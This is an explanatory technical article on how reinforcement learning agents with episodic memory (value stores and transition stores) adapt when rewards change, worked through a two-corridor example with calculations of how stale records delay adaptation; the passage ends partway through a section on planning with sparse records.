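# Episodic memory and one-shot adaptation of AI agents to changed rewards

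## Background: agents, rewards and episodic memory

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Some agents keep an *episodic memory*, a growing collection of records of single past experiences. When such an agent acts, it looks up the situations most like the present one and goes by what happened then. It can use a new record as soon as it has written it, so episodic memory ought to help when the world changes, especially when familiar actions begin to earn different rewards. Hansen (2017), in *Deep Episodic Value Iteration for Model-based Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, reported "one-shot" transfer to tasks with changed rewards by an agent whose neural network received no further training. Language-model agents, which act through tools over many steps, might benefit in the same way when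 they keep notes on earlier tasks for use in later ones. In ordinary use, though, the memory still contains experience from before the change, and an agent that can adapt with a fresh memory may not be able to adapt with an old one.

### Rewards, returns and values

In a simple example, an agent moves through a small building, beginning in a start room with two corridors. The left corridor ends at a goal worth 4, the right corridor ends at a goal worth 2, and no other move earns anything. Each place the agent can be in is a *state*, each move open to it is an *action*, and the number it receives after a move is the *reward*. Reaching a goal ends the *episode*, and the agent starts again. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*.

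The agent tries to maximise the *return*, which is the total reward from a given moment onward. Most work shrinks later rewards by a *discount* factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 4 on the third step adds 0.81 × 4 = 3.24 to the return, compared with the full 4 when γ = 1. Textbooks usually keep γ below 1 so that an endless sum stays finite. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) note in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* that γ can also be 1 in tasks that come in episodes, provided the return is well defined.

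Chance may affect what follows an action, so agents work with expected returns. The *value* of a state is the expected return from that state. *A Short Survey on Memory Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ramani, 2019) defines the *Q-value*, written Q(s, a), as the expected return when the agent starts in state s, takes action a and follows its policy from then on. An agent with correct Q-values for the best policy only has to take the action with the highest Q-value. In the building, with a discount of 1, Q(start room, left) is 4 and Q(start room, right) is 2, so the agent goes left.

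The Q-values of neighbouring states hang together. Under the best policy, the value of an action equals the reward it earns at once plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, s′:

Q(s, a) = expected value of [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

This is the Bellman equation. Stepping into the left corridor earns 0, and the best action inside it is worth 4, so the step is worth 0 + 4 = 4. A reward at the end of a long path therefore determines the value of choices far from it, even those that earn nothing themselves.

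### Weights and records

For a building this small, a table of Q-values would be enough. No table can list every possible camera image or game screen, so *deep* reinforcement learning instead uses a neural network that takes in the image and outputs one Q-value per action. The network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Training takes a batch of past steps, compares the two sides of the Bellman equation for each, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. No single weight corresponds to the fact that the left goal gives a reward of 4. Hansen describes knowledge of rewards and transitions as "baked in" to the value estimates, so a change in rewards normally means retraining.

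Retraining is slow for three reasons, according to *Neural Episodic Control* (Pritzel, Uria and colleagues, 2017), which introduced an agent with a memory of estimated values. The weights have to change in small steps, because a large correction for one situation damages what the network has learned about others, a problem called *catastrophic interference*. Rewards are often rare, so the network gets few examples of what it most needs to predict. And information about a reward passes back along a path only one step at a time. Citing earlier work, the paper reports that deep Q-networks, the standard design of the time, needed more than 200 hours of play on Atari video games to match a person's score after two hours.

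Storing experiences as records avoids most of this. Recording that moving forward in this corridor gave a reward of 4 takes one observation and changes no other record. Ramani points out that weights change too slowly to hold single experiences. In statistics, methods that estimate from stored examples at the time of use, and not from trained weights alone, are called *non-parametric*.

In practice, the two kinds of agent overlap. Deep Q-networks also store past steps, in a "replay buffer", but they use them only for training and do not look them up when choosing an action. Agents with an episodic memory usually still contain a trained network. Because the same camera image seldom occurs twice, the agent has to find records of *similar* situations, and the network helps by turning each observation into a list of numbers, an *embedding*, which the agent can compare with others. If the network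 learned its embeddings from rewards, old rewards have influenced which situations the agent treats as similar, and adding a new record does not change that influence.

### Where episodic control came from

The idea of choosing actions from memories of single events came from neuroscience. In *Hippocampal Contributions to Control* (2007), Lengyel and Dayan asked why an animal should ever rely on such memories when it could use statistics gathered over many events. Researchers had already identified two systems for choosing actions. They linked planning with a model of the world to the prefrontal cortex, and habit, which relies on values learned through long repetition, to the striatum. Lengyel and Dayan proposed a "third way", *episodic control*, which they linked to the hippocampus and the neighbouring medial temporal cortex.

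Whenever the agent receives a larger reward than it expected, their controller stores the exact sequence of states and actions that led to it. If the agent later reaches any state in a stored sequence, it repeats the sequence from that point. If several stored sequences contain that state, it follows the one that earned the most reward.

Lengyel and Dayan tested this rule in simulated decision trees with rewards at the tips. They compared it with a planner that learned the odds of each branch and searched for the best route, adding noise to the planner's calculations to represent limited working memory. With little experience, the episodic controller earned more reward than the noisy planner, and its lead lasted longer in trees that branched more widely. With more experience, the planner overtook the episodic controller, which barely improved. The size of the advantage depends partly on the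 amount of noise, which they chose by hand, and no controller can do better than a planner without noise.

Lengyel and Dayan left changing environments out of their formal analysis, though they thought episodic control particularly important there. They reasoned that continual change limits how much relevant experience an agent can ever have, and that episodic control does well when experience is scarce. This argument does not address memories that have gone out of date, and nothing in the rule removes a sequence that no longer leads to reward. They also considered recalling many episodes at once and weighting each by its closeness to the present situation, but set this aside as psychologically implausible. That objection does not apply to computers, and weighted recall became the usual method in the artificial systems that followed.

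In *Model-Free Episodic Control* (2016), Blundell, Uria and colleagues applied the proposal to deep reinforcement learning to make agents learn faster. Even after an agent finds a highly rewarding series of actions, or a person shows it one, it needs many small weight updates before its behaviour improves. They contrast the hippocampus, which is thought to learn from instances, with the cortex, which is thought to learn statistical summaries, and they regard the fast system as a rough approximation to use while a slower, more general one is still learning. A psychology review, *Reinforcement Learning and Episodic Memory in Humans and Animals* (2017), adds that episodic memory can bridge long delays between an action and its reward. *Why might animals remember?*, a paper on memory research in animals, describes a comparison by Zeng and colleagues in which episodic control learned fastest but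 explored less and tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. Agents that replayed their memories as training material did better in the long run.

### What "one-shot" means

The term was already used in image classification, where a one-shot learner recognises a new kind of object from one or very few labelled examples. In a footnote, Hansen defined it for reinforcement learning as the ability to solve a new task without changing the network's weights. Hansen added that the store "must still be populated with transitions from the new task" (a transition is one recorded step), though this takes orders of magnitude fewer samples than retraining.

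In Hansen's experiments, the store always held five samples from each state, so 75 samples covered the whole of a 15-state task. The agent acted at random while it gathered experience, so that differences in exploration would not affect the comparison with a deep Q-network. The experiments therefore test whether a frozen network can make good use of a small but complete set of current records.

Adapting after one observation is much harder. An agent that has seen the left goal give a new reward once, and nothing since, would have to use that single record to change its choices in rooms where it has no new experience. Any older records of the same goal would weaken the new one's influence. *One-shot adaptation*, meaning coping with a new task after very little new experience and without changing the weights, covers both situations, but success in Hansen's setting is no evidence about the harder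 one.

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026), a survey of agents that adapt with fixed weights, divides the possible tests in a similar way. If changes come only between episodes and the agent receives a clear description of each new task, the test mainly measures whether it can follow the description. If the experimenter clears the agent's history when the change happens, the test measures how fast the agent starts afresh. Hansen's experiments are closest to this case. Run and Ding regard a third case as central, in which the agent has both old and new evidence and has to work out which of it still holds.

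### Four kinds of change

An agent can face changes in the rewards, the transitions (which state follows which action), its observations, or the states it visits. Each kind of change affects a store of records differently.

If the reward at the left goal drops, the agent's old records are still accurate about where each corridor leads but wrong about how much reward that goal gives. If the rewards stay the same but a fallen ceiling blocks the left corridor, the records are wrong about where that corridor leads. If someone repaints the start room, every recorded fact still holds, but the agent may not recognise the room and may consult the wrong records. If the agent starts using only the right corridor, no record becomes false, but the agent collects many new records of that corridor and none of the left one.

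Wibowo and colleagues explain why the last case differs from the others. They break a single step of interaction into parts, each generated by its own rule, and count a change as a shift only if one of these rules changes. For example, obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule constantly produce new scenes, but a shift occurs only when the rule changes, such as when the obstacles start to move at random. Similarly, a change in the states an agent visits usually results from its own learning or from a change elsewhere. The exception is a change in where episodes begin, because starting states have their own rule. *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes a compatible distinction. Changes in rewards or transitions can alter the optimal Q-values, but changes in how often states occur or in how the agent behaves do not. The visits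 still matter for an agent with a memory, because they determine which of its records are recent.

The four kinds of change are not exhaustive. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also includes changes in the available actions, and Wibowo and colleagues include changes in how the policy runs, such as lower numerical precision. Wibowo and colleagues found that the ranking of methods depended on which part had changed, both in published benchmarks and in their own grid-world experiments. The claim that a method adapts to change is therefore weak unless it specifies what changed.

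### What reliable adaptation requires

To count as reliable when rewards change, an agent with memory should choose correctly wherever the change matters, do so without being told of the change, and keep the knowledge that is still valid.

The requirement that an agent choose correctly everywhere comes from Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. They call a method adaptive if it gets close to the best possible return on the original task and again after the change. They test this from starting points throughout the environment, but after the change the agent gathers new experience only near the altered goal. An agent that corrects its behaviour only near the goal therefore fails. Learning speed on a single task is a poor predictor of adaptivity. Of three simple planning methods that learned the original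 task about equally well, only one adapted.

Telling the agent that something has changed makes the problem easier, and may make it a different problem. Run and Ding observe that when an agent succeeds after a clear signal, it mostly shows that it can use the signal. Without a signal, the agent has to infer the change from rewards and outcomes, and sometimes its observations don't reveal the change. Wibowo and colleagues imagine an agent that starts on the left 70 per cent of the time and has a working camera. Later it starts on the left only 30 per cent of the time, and the camera's image is mirrored. Before it moves, it sees "left" 70 per cent of the time in both periods.

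Keeping valid knowledge conflicts with the other two demands. An agent that wiped its memory after every surprise would have to relearn the layout of a whole building because one goal had changed. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes an "interference-forgetting dilemma", in which old data interferes with learning about the change, but discarding it makes the agent forget the parts of the world that stayed the same. Run and Ding count a piece of evidence as valid if using it leads to decisions at least as good, under present conditions, as ignoring it would. An old record can pass that test while a recent one fails, so age alone does not determine what to drop. Some forgetting may even help. In *Forgetting Enhances Episodic Control With Structured Memories*, Yalnizyan-Carson and Richards (2022) found that maze-running agents did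 slightly better when they dropped a moderate share of their oldest records, provided that their representation of places reflected the layout of the maze.

### The two-corridor example

The building can now serve as a test case, with numbers from Wan and colleagues. The left goal is worth 4 and the right goal 2. A one-way door shuts behind the agent when it enters the left corridor, so that from there it can only go on to the left goal. The agent first explores the whole building and stores what it finds. Then the left goal drops to 1. Nobody announces this, and for a while every episode begins inside the left corridor, which means that the agent sees the new reward there and gathers no new experience anywhere else. Wan and colleagues use a discount below 1; with a discount of 1 the length of a corridor plays no part, and the correct values are these:

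| State and action | Reward at once, before → after | Correct Q-value, before → after | New experience since the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start room, go left | 0 → 0 | 4 → 1 | No |
| Start room, go right | 0 → 0 | 2 → 2 | No |
| Left corridor, go on to the goal | 4 → 1 | 4 → 1 | Yes |
| Right corridor, go on to the goal | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 | No |

The next episode begins in the start room again. Going right is now better, by 2 to 1. The agent has to choose using old records from the whole building and new records from only the left corridor.

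## Analysis: memories that store values

Whether the agent turns right in the start room depends on what its records contain. The simplest design is a *value store*, in which each record pairs a situation and an action with a return, either received or estimated. The agent looks up one number for each action and takes the action with the highest number. The records leave out the rewards of individual steps and the states that followed, so the agent cannot later tell which part of an old return has changed.

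### Keeping the highest return

The Model-Free Episodic Control agent of Blundell and colleagues keeps one table of returns for each action. When an episode ends, the agent goes back through its steps from last to first, adds up the return R that followed each step, and updates the entry for that state and action:

- If the table has no entry yet, Q(s, a) ← R.
- If it has one, Q(s, a) ← max{Q(s, a), R}.

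An entry is therefore the highest return the agent has ever obtained from that state with that action, not the average. This makes sense in a *deterministic* world, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. If the agent goes left and then makes a mistake later, the low return doesn't show that going left was a bad choice. But if outcomes depend on chance, one lucky result can leave the value too high permanently. Blundell and colleagues acknowledge that the rule would make an agent strongly risk-seeking in such a world, because "the stored value can never decrease". They also tried storing the latest return instead of the highest, but this did worse in preliminary experiments.

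*Model-Based Episodic Memory Induces Dynamic Hybrid Controls* (Le, Karimpanal George and colleagues, 2021) tested the rule on noisy versions of standard control problems. On Cart Pole, a pole-balancing task, Model-Free Episodic Control learned quickly but never solved the problem. The paper attributes this failure to over-optimistic values.

For a state that is not in its tables, the agent takes an equally weighted average of the values of the k states with the nearest embeddings. Blundell and colleagues used k = 11 for Atari games and k = 50 for Labyrinth, a set of three-dimensional mazes. If the table does contain the state, the agent uses only the stored value. Exact matches made up between 10 and 60 per cent of lookups in the Atari games, which are deterministic and have only thirty possible starting states, but less than 0.1 per cent in Labyrinth. Taking the maximum therefore mattered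 a good deal in Atari but hardly at all in Labyrinth, where nearly every return became a new entry.

In *Is prioritized sweeping the better episodic control?*, Brea (2017) explains why the rule works well in a world that stays the same. Prioritized sweeping is a planning method that starts from a surprising outcome and updates the states that lead to it, beginning with the largest changes. Brea showed that it computes the same values as episodic control in a deterministic tree, where only one path leads to each state. The two-corridor building is such a tree.

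The result depends on values starting low and only rising. If the designer sets very high initial values to encourage exploration, prioritized sweeping lowers them as evidence comes in, but taking the maximum leaves them unchanged. The same problem occurs when a reward falls. The old value of 4 is now too high, but taking the maximum keeps it at 4 even after returns of 1.

### Neural Episodic Control, step by step

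Pritzel and colleagues dropped the maximum and trained the embedding on rewards. Their agent, Neural Episodic Control, also keeps a separate memory for each action. Each memory is a list of *keys*, which are embeddings of past situations, with a value for each key.

When the agent sees a new screen, a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, turns it into a key h. For each action, the agent then compares h with the keys hᵢ in that action's memory and takes a weighted average of their values vᵢ:

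Q(s, a) = Σ wᵢvᵢ, where wᵢ = k(h, hᵢ) / Σⱼ k(h, hⱼ)

The function k is the *kernel*, which turns the distance between two embeddings into a weight. Pritzel and colleagues chose an inverse-distance kernel:

k(h, hᵢ) = 1 / (‖h − hᵢ‖² + δ), with δ = 0.001

A record at distance 0 gets a raw weight of 1,000, one at distance 0.1 about 91, and one at distance 1 about 1. The agent then divides each weight by the total so that they add up to 1. Pritzel and colleagues preferred this kernel to the bell-shaped Gaussian because a Gaussian puts almost all the weight on one record when every neighbour is far away. To save time, the agent uses only the 50 nearest records. The formula does not depend on when the agent wrote a record.

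The agent usually takes the action with the highest average and occasionally a random one. It then needs a value to store for the step it has just taken. It waits N = 100 steps, adds up the rewards, and estimates everything after that from its own memory:

Q⁽ᴺ⁾(sₜ, aₜ) = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γ⁹⁹rₜ₊₉₉ + γ¹⁰⁰ · max Q(sₜ₊₁₀₀, a′)

In Atari, 100 steps are a little under seven seconds of play. Nishio and Yamane (2019), in *Random Projection in Neural Episodic Control*, describe the choice of N as a compromise. One-step targets vary little but pass rewards back slowly, whereas whole-episode returns pass them back quickly but vary more. They note that Rainbow, another deep Q-learning agent, does better with an N of 3 or 5. With a long horizon, most of a target comes from rewards the agent has just received. But with γ = 0.99, the stored value 100 steps ahead still has a weight of 0.37, so it can distort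 a new target if it is out of date. If the episode ends within those 100 steps, as in the two-corridor building, the target is the return.

How the agent stores the target depends on whether the key is already in memory. If exactly the same key is there, the agent moves the old value towards the target:

Qᵢ ← Qᵢ + α(Q⁽ᴺ⁾ − Qᵢ)

Pritzel and colleagues found that the learning rate α could be high, so a few visits are enough to correct a stored value. If the key is not already in memory, the agent adds the key and the target as a new record and leaves the old records unchanged.

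Exact matches require the network to give the same screen the same key each time, but training keeps changing the network. Hansen points out that the memory holds only embeddings, so the agent cannot run old observations through the updated network. Training also adjusts the stored keys a little, but not necessarily enough to match the keys the updated network would produce. Le and colleagues, whose memory also uses trained embeddings as keys, report that exact matches are rare.

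Each memory holds up to 500,000 records. When it is full, the agent overwrites the record that has gone longest without appearing among the neighbours in a lookup. This removes records the agent no longer uses, but it tends to preserve *stale records*, which were correct when written but no longer are, if they belong to places the agent often visits. For example, every visit to the start room brings up the old start-room records, which protects them from being overwritten.

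Alongside these fast updates, the agent trains slowly on random samples from a buffer of its last 100,000 states. This training adjusts the network, the keys and the stored values. The buffer holds the originally calculated targets, so for some time after a reward change, training still fits old returns.

### The two corridors

Before the reward at the left goal drops, both agents have stored the correct values, including 4 for going left from the start room and 4 for continuing along the left corridor. After the drop, every episode begins inside the left corridor and ends with a return of 1.

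Model-Free Episodic Control keeps the larger of the new return, 1, and the stored value, 4, so even its corridor record stays wrong. Neural Episodic Control corrects that record if the key matches exactly. With α = 0.5, for example, the value falls from 4 to 2.5, then to 1.75, and continues towards 1. However, no episode has passed through the start room, so neither agent has updated its record there. When an episode next begins in that room, both agents compare 4 for left with 2 for right and go left.

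The corrected corridor record could influence this choice only if the network gave the corridor and the start room similar embeddings. At a distance of 1, the record would have about a thousandth of the weight of an exact match. If going left and continuing along the corridor are different actions, their records are in separate memories, and similar embeddings would make no difference.

Other agents that store values fail in the same way, so episodic memory is not the cause of this failure. The review *Predictive representations* (2024) describes a two-step task in which the starting states never appear while the outcomes are changing. A learner that relies only on stored values still prefers the starting state that used to be better. Wan and colleagues observed the same failure in a grid world with Sarsa(λ), which learns values without an episodic memory. After the reward at one goal dropped,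 its policy still led to that goal.

### Old records outvote new ones

Going left from the start room at least gives the agent a return of 1 for the choice that matters. How soon the agent then changes its preference depends on how it stores that return.

| Memory | Value of going left after each return of 1 | Returns of 1 before the agent goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Model-Free Episodic Control, exact match | 4, 4, 4, … | No number is enough |
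| Neural Episodic Control, exact match, α = 0.5 | 2.5, 1.75, … | 2 |
| Neural Episodic Control, no exact match, nine old records | 3.7, 3.45, 3.25, … | 19 |

In the first case, exploration does not help, because a random move to the right earns 2, which matches the stored value and is still less than 4.

In the last case, the agent has nine old records of the start room with a value of 4, perhaps because it saw the room from slightly different angles. Each new visit adds a record with a value of 1. If all the records are equally near the current view, they have equal weights, and after n new visits the average is

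(9 × 4 + n × 1) / (9 + n)

The average for going left is below 2 when 36 + n < 18 + 2n, that is, when n is greater than 18. With 18 new records the two actions tie, and with 19 the average for going left is 55/28, or about 1.96. By then the agent has earned 1 in each of nineteen episodes in which it could have earned 2.

In general, with m old records, the number of new ones must exceed

m × (old value − rival value) / (rival value − new value)

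The agent adapts most slowly when the new value is only slightly worse than the alternative. If the right goal were worth 1.6, the agent would need 37 new records to adapt. The limit of 50 neighbours stops these numbers from growing indefinitely, but it doesn't favour recent experience. If the memory holds many old and new records that are equally near, at least 34 of the 50 the agent retrieves have to be new for it to adapt.

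This calculation depends heavily on the assumption of equal distances. If the new records were at a distance of 0.1 and the nine old ones at 0.3, each new record would have about eight times the weight of an old one, and three new records would be enough. If the distances were swapped, the agent would need far more than 19. An embedding could therefore speed up adaptation, but only if it placed the old records further away than the new ones. A change in reward alone provides no basis for separating them, because the start room looks the same as before.

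Model-Free Episodic Control also dilutes old returns when it finds no exact match for a state, because it stores the new return of 1 as a separate entry and averages it with the others. It could therefore eventually adapt to a fall in reward in a setting like Labyrinth, but never in a simpler world where the same states recur exactly.

### Changes that a value store handles quickly

Value stores work best when the agent finds something better. Suppose it tries a third door in the start room for the first time and finds a goal worth 6. At the end of the episode, Model-Free Episodic Control records a value of 6 for every step that led there, and in the next episode the agent takes the same door. Neural Episodic Control does almost as well, because its memory has no earlier records of that door to dilute the new one. An ordinary Q-learner would have to pass the reward back one step at a time.

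If the reward behind a familiar door on the right rises from 2 to 6, Model-Free Episodic Control needs only one trip from the start room to value going right above the 4 for going left, provided that the state matches exactly. Neural Episodic Control, with nine old records of 2 and no exact match, needs ten trips before its average for going right exceeds 4. It is also less likely to make those trips, since its estimate for going right is still lower.

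Both agents fail to adapt even to a rise in reward if they see it away from the place where they choose a direction. If every episode begins in the right corridor once the reward at its goal rises to 6, the start-room record for going right stays at 2, because each agent records returns only for the states it passed through in that episode.

Brea found that this limits episodic control even when nothing changes. In a maze where many paths cross, an agent that has travelled from A to B in one episode and from B to C in another could work out how to get from A to C. Prioritized sweeping makes such connections and did nearly as well as possible, even when Brea erased its model of the maze after every episode. Episodic control learned fast at first, but an ordinary Q-learner with an incentive to explore soon overtook it. Some later designs do connect their records, such as ERLAM, which *Agentic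 Episodic Control* (2025) describes as building a graph over the items in memory and passing new values along it.

When a corridor is blocked, the stored return for entering it is too high, just as it is when a reward falls. Le and colleagues tested a more extreme case, a small maze whose layout changed at random in every episode. Model-Free Episodic Control completed fewer episodes than an agent that moved at random. A deep Q-network also did worse than random, so the memory was not the only reason for the failure.

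### Training a network on remembered returns

Many later methods use the memory to train a network, which then chooses the actions. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Memory Deep Q-Networks*, added a second target to the usual training of a deep Q-network. The network's estimate Q should be close both to the ordinary one-step target S and to H, the best return in memory for that state and action:

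loss = (Q − S)² + λ(Q − H)², with λ = 0.1

The agent builds the table of best returns with the same rule as Model-Free Episodic Control and uses it only during training. In most of the Atari games, more than 95 per cent of lookups found an entry. Lin and colleagues also tried a version that used the current episode's return instead of the best one. It learned less well on the games they tested, so using the best return is an advantage when the game doesn't change.

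When rewards fall, the network's values are also too high, but by less than the table's. Suppose the agent has gathered enough new experience throughout the building that only the table of best returns is out of date. The loss is smallest at Q = (S + 0.1H)/1.1. For the last step to the left goal, S is 1 and H is still 4, so Q is 1.27 instead of the correct 1. One step earlier, S is 1.27 and Q is 1.52. In the two-corridor building this is less than 2, so the agent goes right.

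The error grows with distance, though. Over the next three steps back from the goal, the values are 1.75, 1.95 and 2.14. With two equally long corridors and a start room five steps from each goal, the network would continue to assign a higher value to the left one, however much more experience it had. This calculation uses the loss as written. For Atari, Lin and colleagues also capped the gradients, which weakens the influence of H, and limited rewards to between −1 and 1, so rewards of 4, 2 and 1 would all have counted as 1.

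In *Generalizable Episodic Memory for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Ye and colleagues (2021) store whole trajectories and regularly recalculate the best return from each step. At every step they take the higher of two numbers, the return along the recorded path and the network's current estimate. A good result on one trajectory can therefore raise the values on another. But if the network still has a high estimate for the left corridor, a recorded return of 1 does not lower the target for the step before it. Hu and colleagues use a second network to counter overestimates caused by random error. Their proof that the values converge to the correct ones assumes deterministic transitions and a single fixed task.

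Some agents that act directly from memory also still use the maximum. *Two-Memory Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses it unchanged. *Continuous Episodic Control* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2022) extends it to actions that vary continuously, such as a steering angle, and makes it stricter. When a new state is within a set distance of a stored one, the agent replaces the old record only if the new return is higher, and otherwise discards the new experience.

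In the start room, such an agent would keep a single record, "left, 4". It would discard the return of 2 from going right because it already has a better record for that spot. When the reward at the left goal drops to 1, the agent would discard that return too, so new returns could not override the old record. It would also have no record of going right.

Le and colleagues replaced the maximum with an average. Each new return moves the values of neighbouring records towards it, the nearest ones most, so values can fall as well as rise. Their agent also relies less on stored values when choosing an action. It predicts the immediate reward and where the action will lead, and looks up a value only for what comes after.

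In the start room, it would predict that going left leads into the left corridor, find a value there that has already dropped towards 1, and go right. For this to work, a path that enters the corridor from the start room must have a similar embedding to one that begins in the corridor. The value one step ahead must also already reflect the new reward. If the corridor were a row of rooms and every episode since the change had begun in the last one, the value of the first room would still be 4.

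## Analysis: memories that store transitions and plan from them

A *transition store* records the state, action, immediate reward and next state for each step, details that a value store leaves out. The agent plans from these records to calculate values, so it can use a new reward in the left corridor to revise its choice in the start room without first returning there.

To plan, the agent has to join records into paths. This is easy in the two-corridor building, where one record ends in the left corridor and another begins there. With camera images or continuous positions, one record almost never starts in the exact state where another ended.

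### Kernel-based reinforcement learning

*Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ormoneit and Sen, 2002) joins records by similarity, treating each stored next state as a weighted mixture of stored starting states. Suppose a robot has records of steps that began 3 metres and 4 metres along a hallway, and of another step that ended at 3.4 metres. The method might represent that end point by giving the 3-metre start a weight of 60 per cent and the 4-metre start a weight of 40 per cent. The planner then assumes a 60 per cent chance that the next step will go as it did from 3 metres and a 40 per cent chance that it will go as it did from 4 metres.

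Every planned step therefore ends in a stored state. A problem with infinitely many positions becomes one with only as many states as there are records, and *value iteration* can solve it by applying the Bellman equation to all the states, over and over, until the values settle. Barreto, Precup and Pineau (2014), in *Practical Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out the construction in full. Each update is

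V(x) ← maxₐ Σᵢ κₐ(x, sᵢ) · [rᵢ + γV(s′ᵢ)]

where

- x is a stored next state, and V(x) is the current estimate of its value;
- i runs over the records of action a, and record i holds the starting state sᵢ, the reward rᵢ and the next state s′ᵢ;
- κₐ(x, sᵢ) is the weight of record i, equal to k(x, sᵢ) / Σⱼ k(x, sⱼ), where the kernel k shrinks with distance and j runs over the same records as i;
- γ is the discount, and maxₐ picks the action with the highest sum.

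To choose an action, the agent substitutes its current state for x and compares the sums for each action. Neural Episodic Control averages stored returns, whereas here the agent averages an observed reward plus a value it has just recalculated. Ormoneit and Sen showed that the calculation reaches the same solution from any starting values, so an earlier estimate of 4 lasts only if the records still support it.

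### Deep Episodic Value Iteration

Kernel-based planning needs enough records to cover the space of possible states, and that number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. An image has thousands of dimensions. Hansen therefore applied the same planning to embeddings from a trained network, the *encoder*. To choose an action, Deep Episodic Value Iteration goes through these steps:

1. Draw a random set of stored transitions for each action.
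2. Run the current observation, and all the starting and next states in the sample, through the encoder.
3. Compare every next state with every starting state and turn the similarities into weights.
4. Set all values to 0 and apply the kernel-based update a fixed number of times, K.
5. Use the resulting values to compare the actions open to the agent now.

Unlike Neural Episodic Control, the agent stores the observations themselves, so it can encode all of them afresh with the current network.

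The weights in step 3 come from a *softmax* of cosine similarity:

κ(x, sᵢ) = exp(cos(x, sᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(cos(x, sⱼ))

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It is never negative here, because the last layer of Hansen's encoder outputs no negative numbers. A perfect match therefore gets at most e, or about 2.7, times the weight of an unrelated record. If a task has 15 states with equally many records each, the records of the correct state get at most 16 per cent of the total weight. The printed formula has no parameter that would concentrate the weight on the best matches. Planning can still rank the actions correctly, as the two-corridor example will show, but the differences between their values shrink.

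The agent performs a fixed number of updates, K, so its values include rewards only up to K steps ahead. Hansen fixed K because each planning step adds to the computation that training has to backpropagate through. A sufficient K was easy to find for his small tasks, but in a larger environment, a reward change more than K steps away would not affect the agent's choice.

Training adjusts only the encoder, using the ordinary Q-learning error. One problem is that the training signal has to travel back through all K updates, so the calculations behind the short-term predictions receive it last. Hansen solved this by adding a loss at every planning step. The agent makes K predictions for the same state and action, one for each horizon, and compares each with its own target:

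y₁ = r, and yᵢ = r + γ · max Qᵢ₋₁(s′, a′) for i > 1

In the start room, for example, the target for going left is 0 at a horizon of one step and 4 at a horizon of two. The training loss is the average of the K squared errors.

Drawing a new random sample at each training step keeps the encoder from relying on particular records. It also keeps memory use constant, because the sample size doesn't change as the store grows. After training, the records supply the rewards and transitions, and the frozen encoder supplies only the similarities, which may still reflect the old rewards.

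### The two corridors with current records

Suppose the store holds one record for each move in the building, the agent considers only the moves each place allows, and the encoder distinguishes the places perfectly. Before the change, planning gives the correct values of 4 for going left from the start room and 2 for going right.

Then the left goal drops to 1. The agent starts an episode inside the left corridor, receives 1, and replaces the old reward record with the new one. The next time it plans, it values both the left corridor and going left from the start room at 1, so it goes right on its first visit to the start room after the change. It needs no new experience there because the old record of where the left door leads is still correct.

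This result also holds with the blurred weights of Hansen's softmax. If the two corridors have embeddings at right angles, each gets 73 per cent of its value from its own reward record and 27 per cent from the other's. After the change, the left corridor is worth 0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × 2 = 1.27, and the right corridor 1.73. The agent still goes right, but the margin falls from 1 to 0.46.

### Old rewards in the plan

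Neither algorithm removes old reward records. If the store holds nine records of 4 for the left goal and one of 1, all with equal weight, the estimated value of the left corridor is 3.7. Planning carries this wrong average back to the start room, and to every other room from which the agent would head for the left goal, as efficiently as it would carry a correct value.

The calculation is the same as for the value store without exact matches, so the agent again needs 19 new records before it prefers the right. But it can collect them wherever the new reward appears. After 19 episodes that begin in the left corridor, an agent with a transition store goes right the first time it returns to the start room. An agent with a value store has learned nothing about the start room by then and will still make 19 poor choices there before it switches.

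Random sampling can also cause the agent to miss the new reward record. If Deep Episodic Value Iteration draws five of the ten reward records for a decision, the sample will exclude the new one half the time, and the agent will plan as if nothing had changed.

Averaging can do even more damage if the change affects a transition. Suppose the goals are worth 4 and 2 again, but rubble blocks the left door, so going left leaves the agent in the start room. The store holds one old record in which the door led to the corridor and n new ones in which it did not. The planner treats these as random outcomes of the same action and estimates that each attempt succeeds with probability 1/(n + 1). With a discount factor of 1, delay does not reduce the value of a reward, so the planner still computes a value of 4 for trying until the door works, no matter how often the agent has failed. With a discount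 factor of 0.9, the agent gives up after 11 failures.

Both errors come from treating a change as randomness. For transitions, Brea suggests overwriting earlier outcomes with the latest one if the world is deterministic, and giving recent outcomes more weight if it isn't. The agent could track how often each transition changes to decide which to do. Overwriting rewards in the same way would correct the stored reward for the left goal after one visit. But Brea's method uses a table, where the agent can tell that two records concern the same state. With images, it can only judge how similar they are.

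Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, compare stored transitions with a learned model of the environment. They point out that a store is equivalent to a perfect model on the states it covers, whereas a learned model may predict transitions that could never happen. Their argument assumes that the environment's dynamics stay the same. After a change, the store models a mixture of the old and new environments. *When Remembering and Planning are Worth it*, a 2026 study of navigation under change, offers some evidence that this mixture can still be useful. Agents that remembered and planned did substantially better than an agent that only followed a smell, as long as the changes and uncertainty were not too large.

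Some language-model agents also use transition stores. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) describes an agent that predicts the result of an action before taking it. The agent retrieves past transitions with similar actions and puts them in the prompt as analogies. Each entry contains a state, an action and an observation but no date, so the model can detect an outdated entry only from its content.

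### Planning where records are thin

The weights on an action's records always add up to 1, even if all the records are far away. Suppose the agent has never tried turning left inside the right corridor. All its records of turning left come from the start room, so they get the full weight, and the planner predicts that turning left in the right corridor leads to the left corridor. Before the drop, this would have raised the value of the right corridor from 2 to 4.

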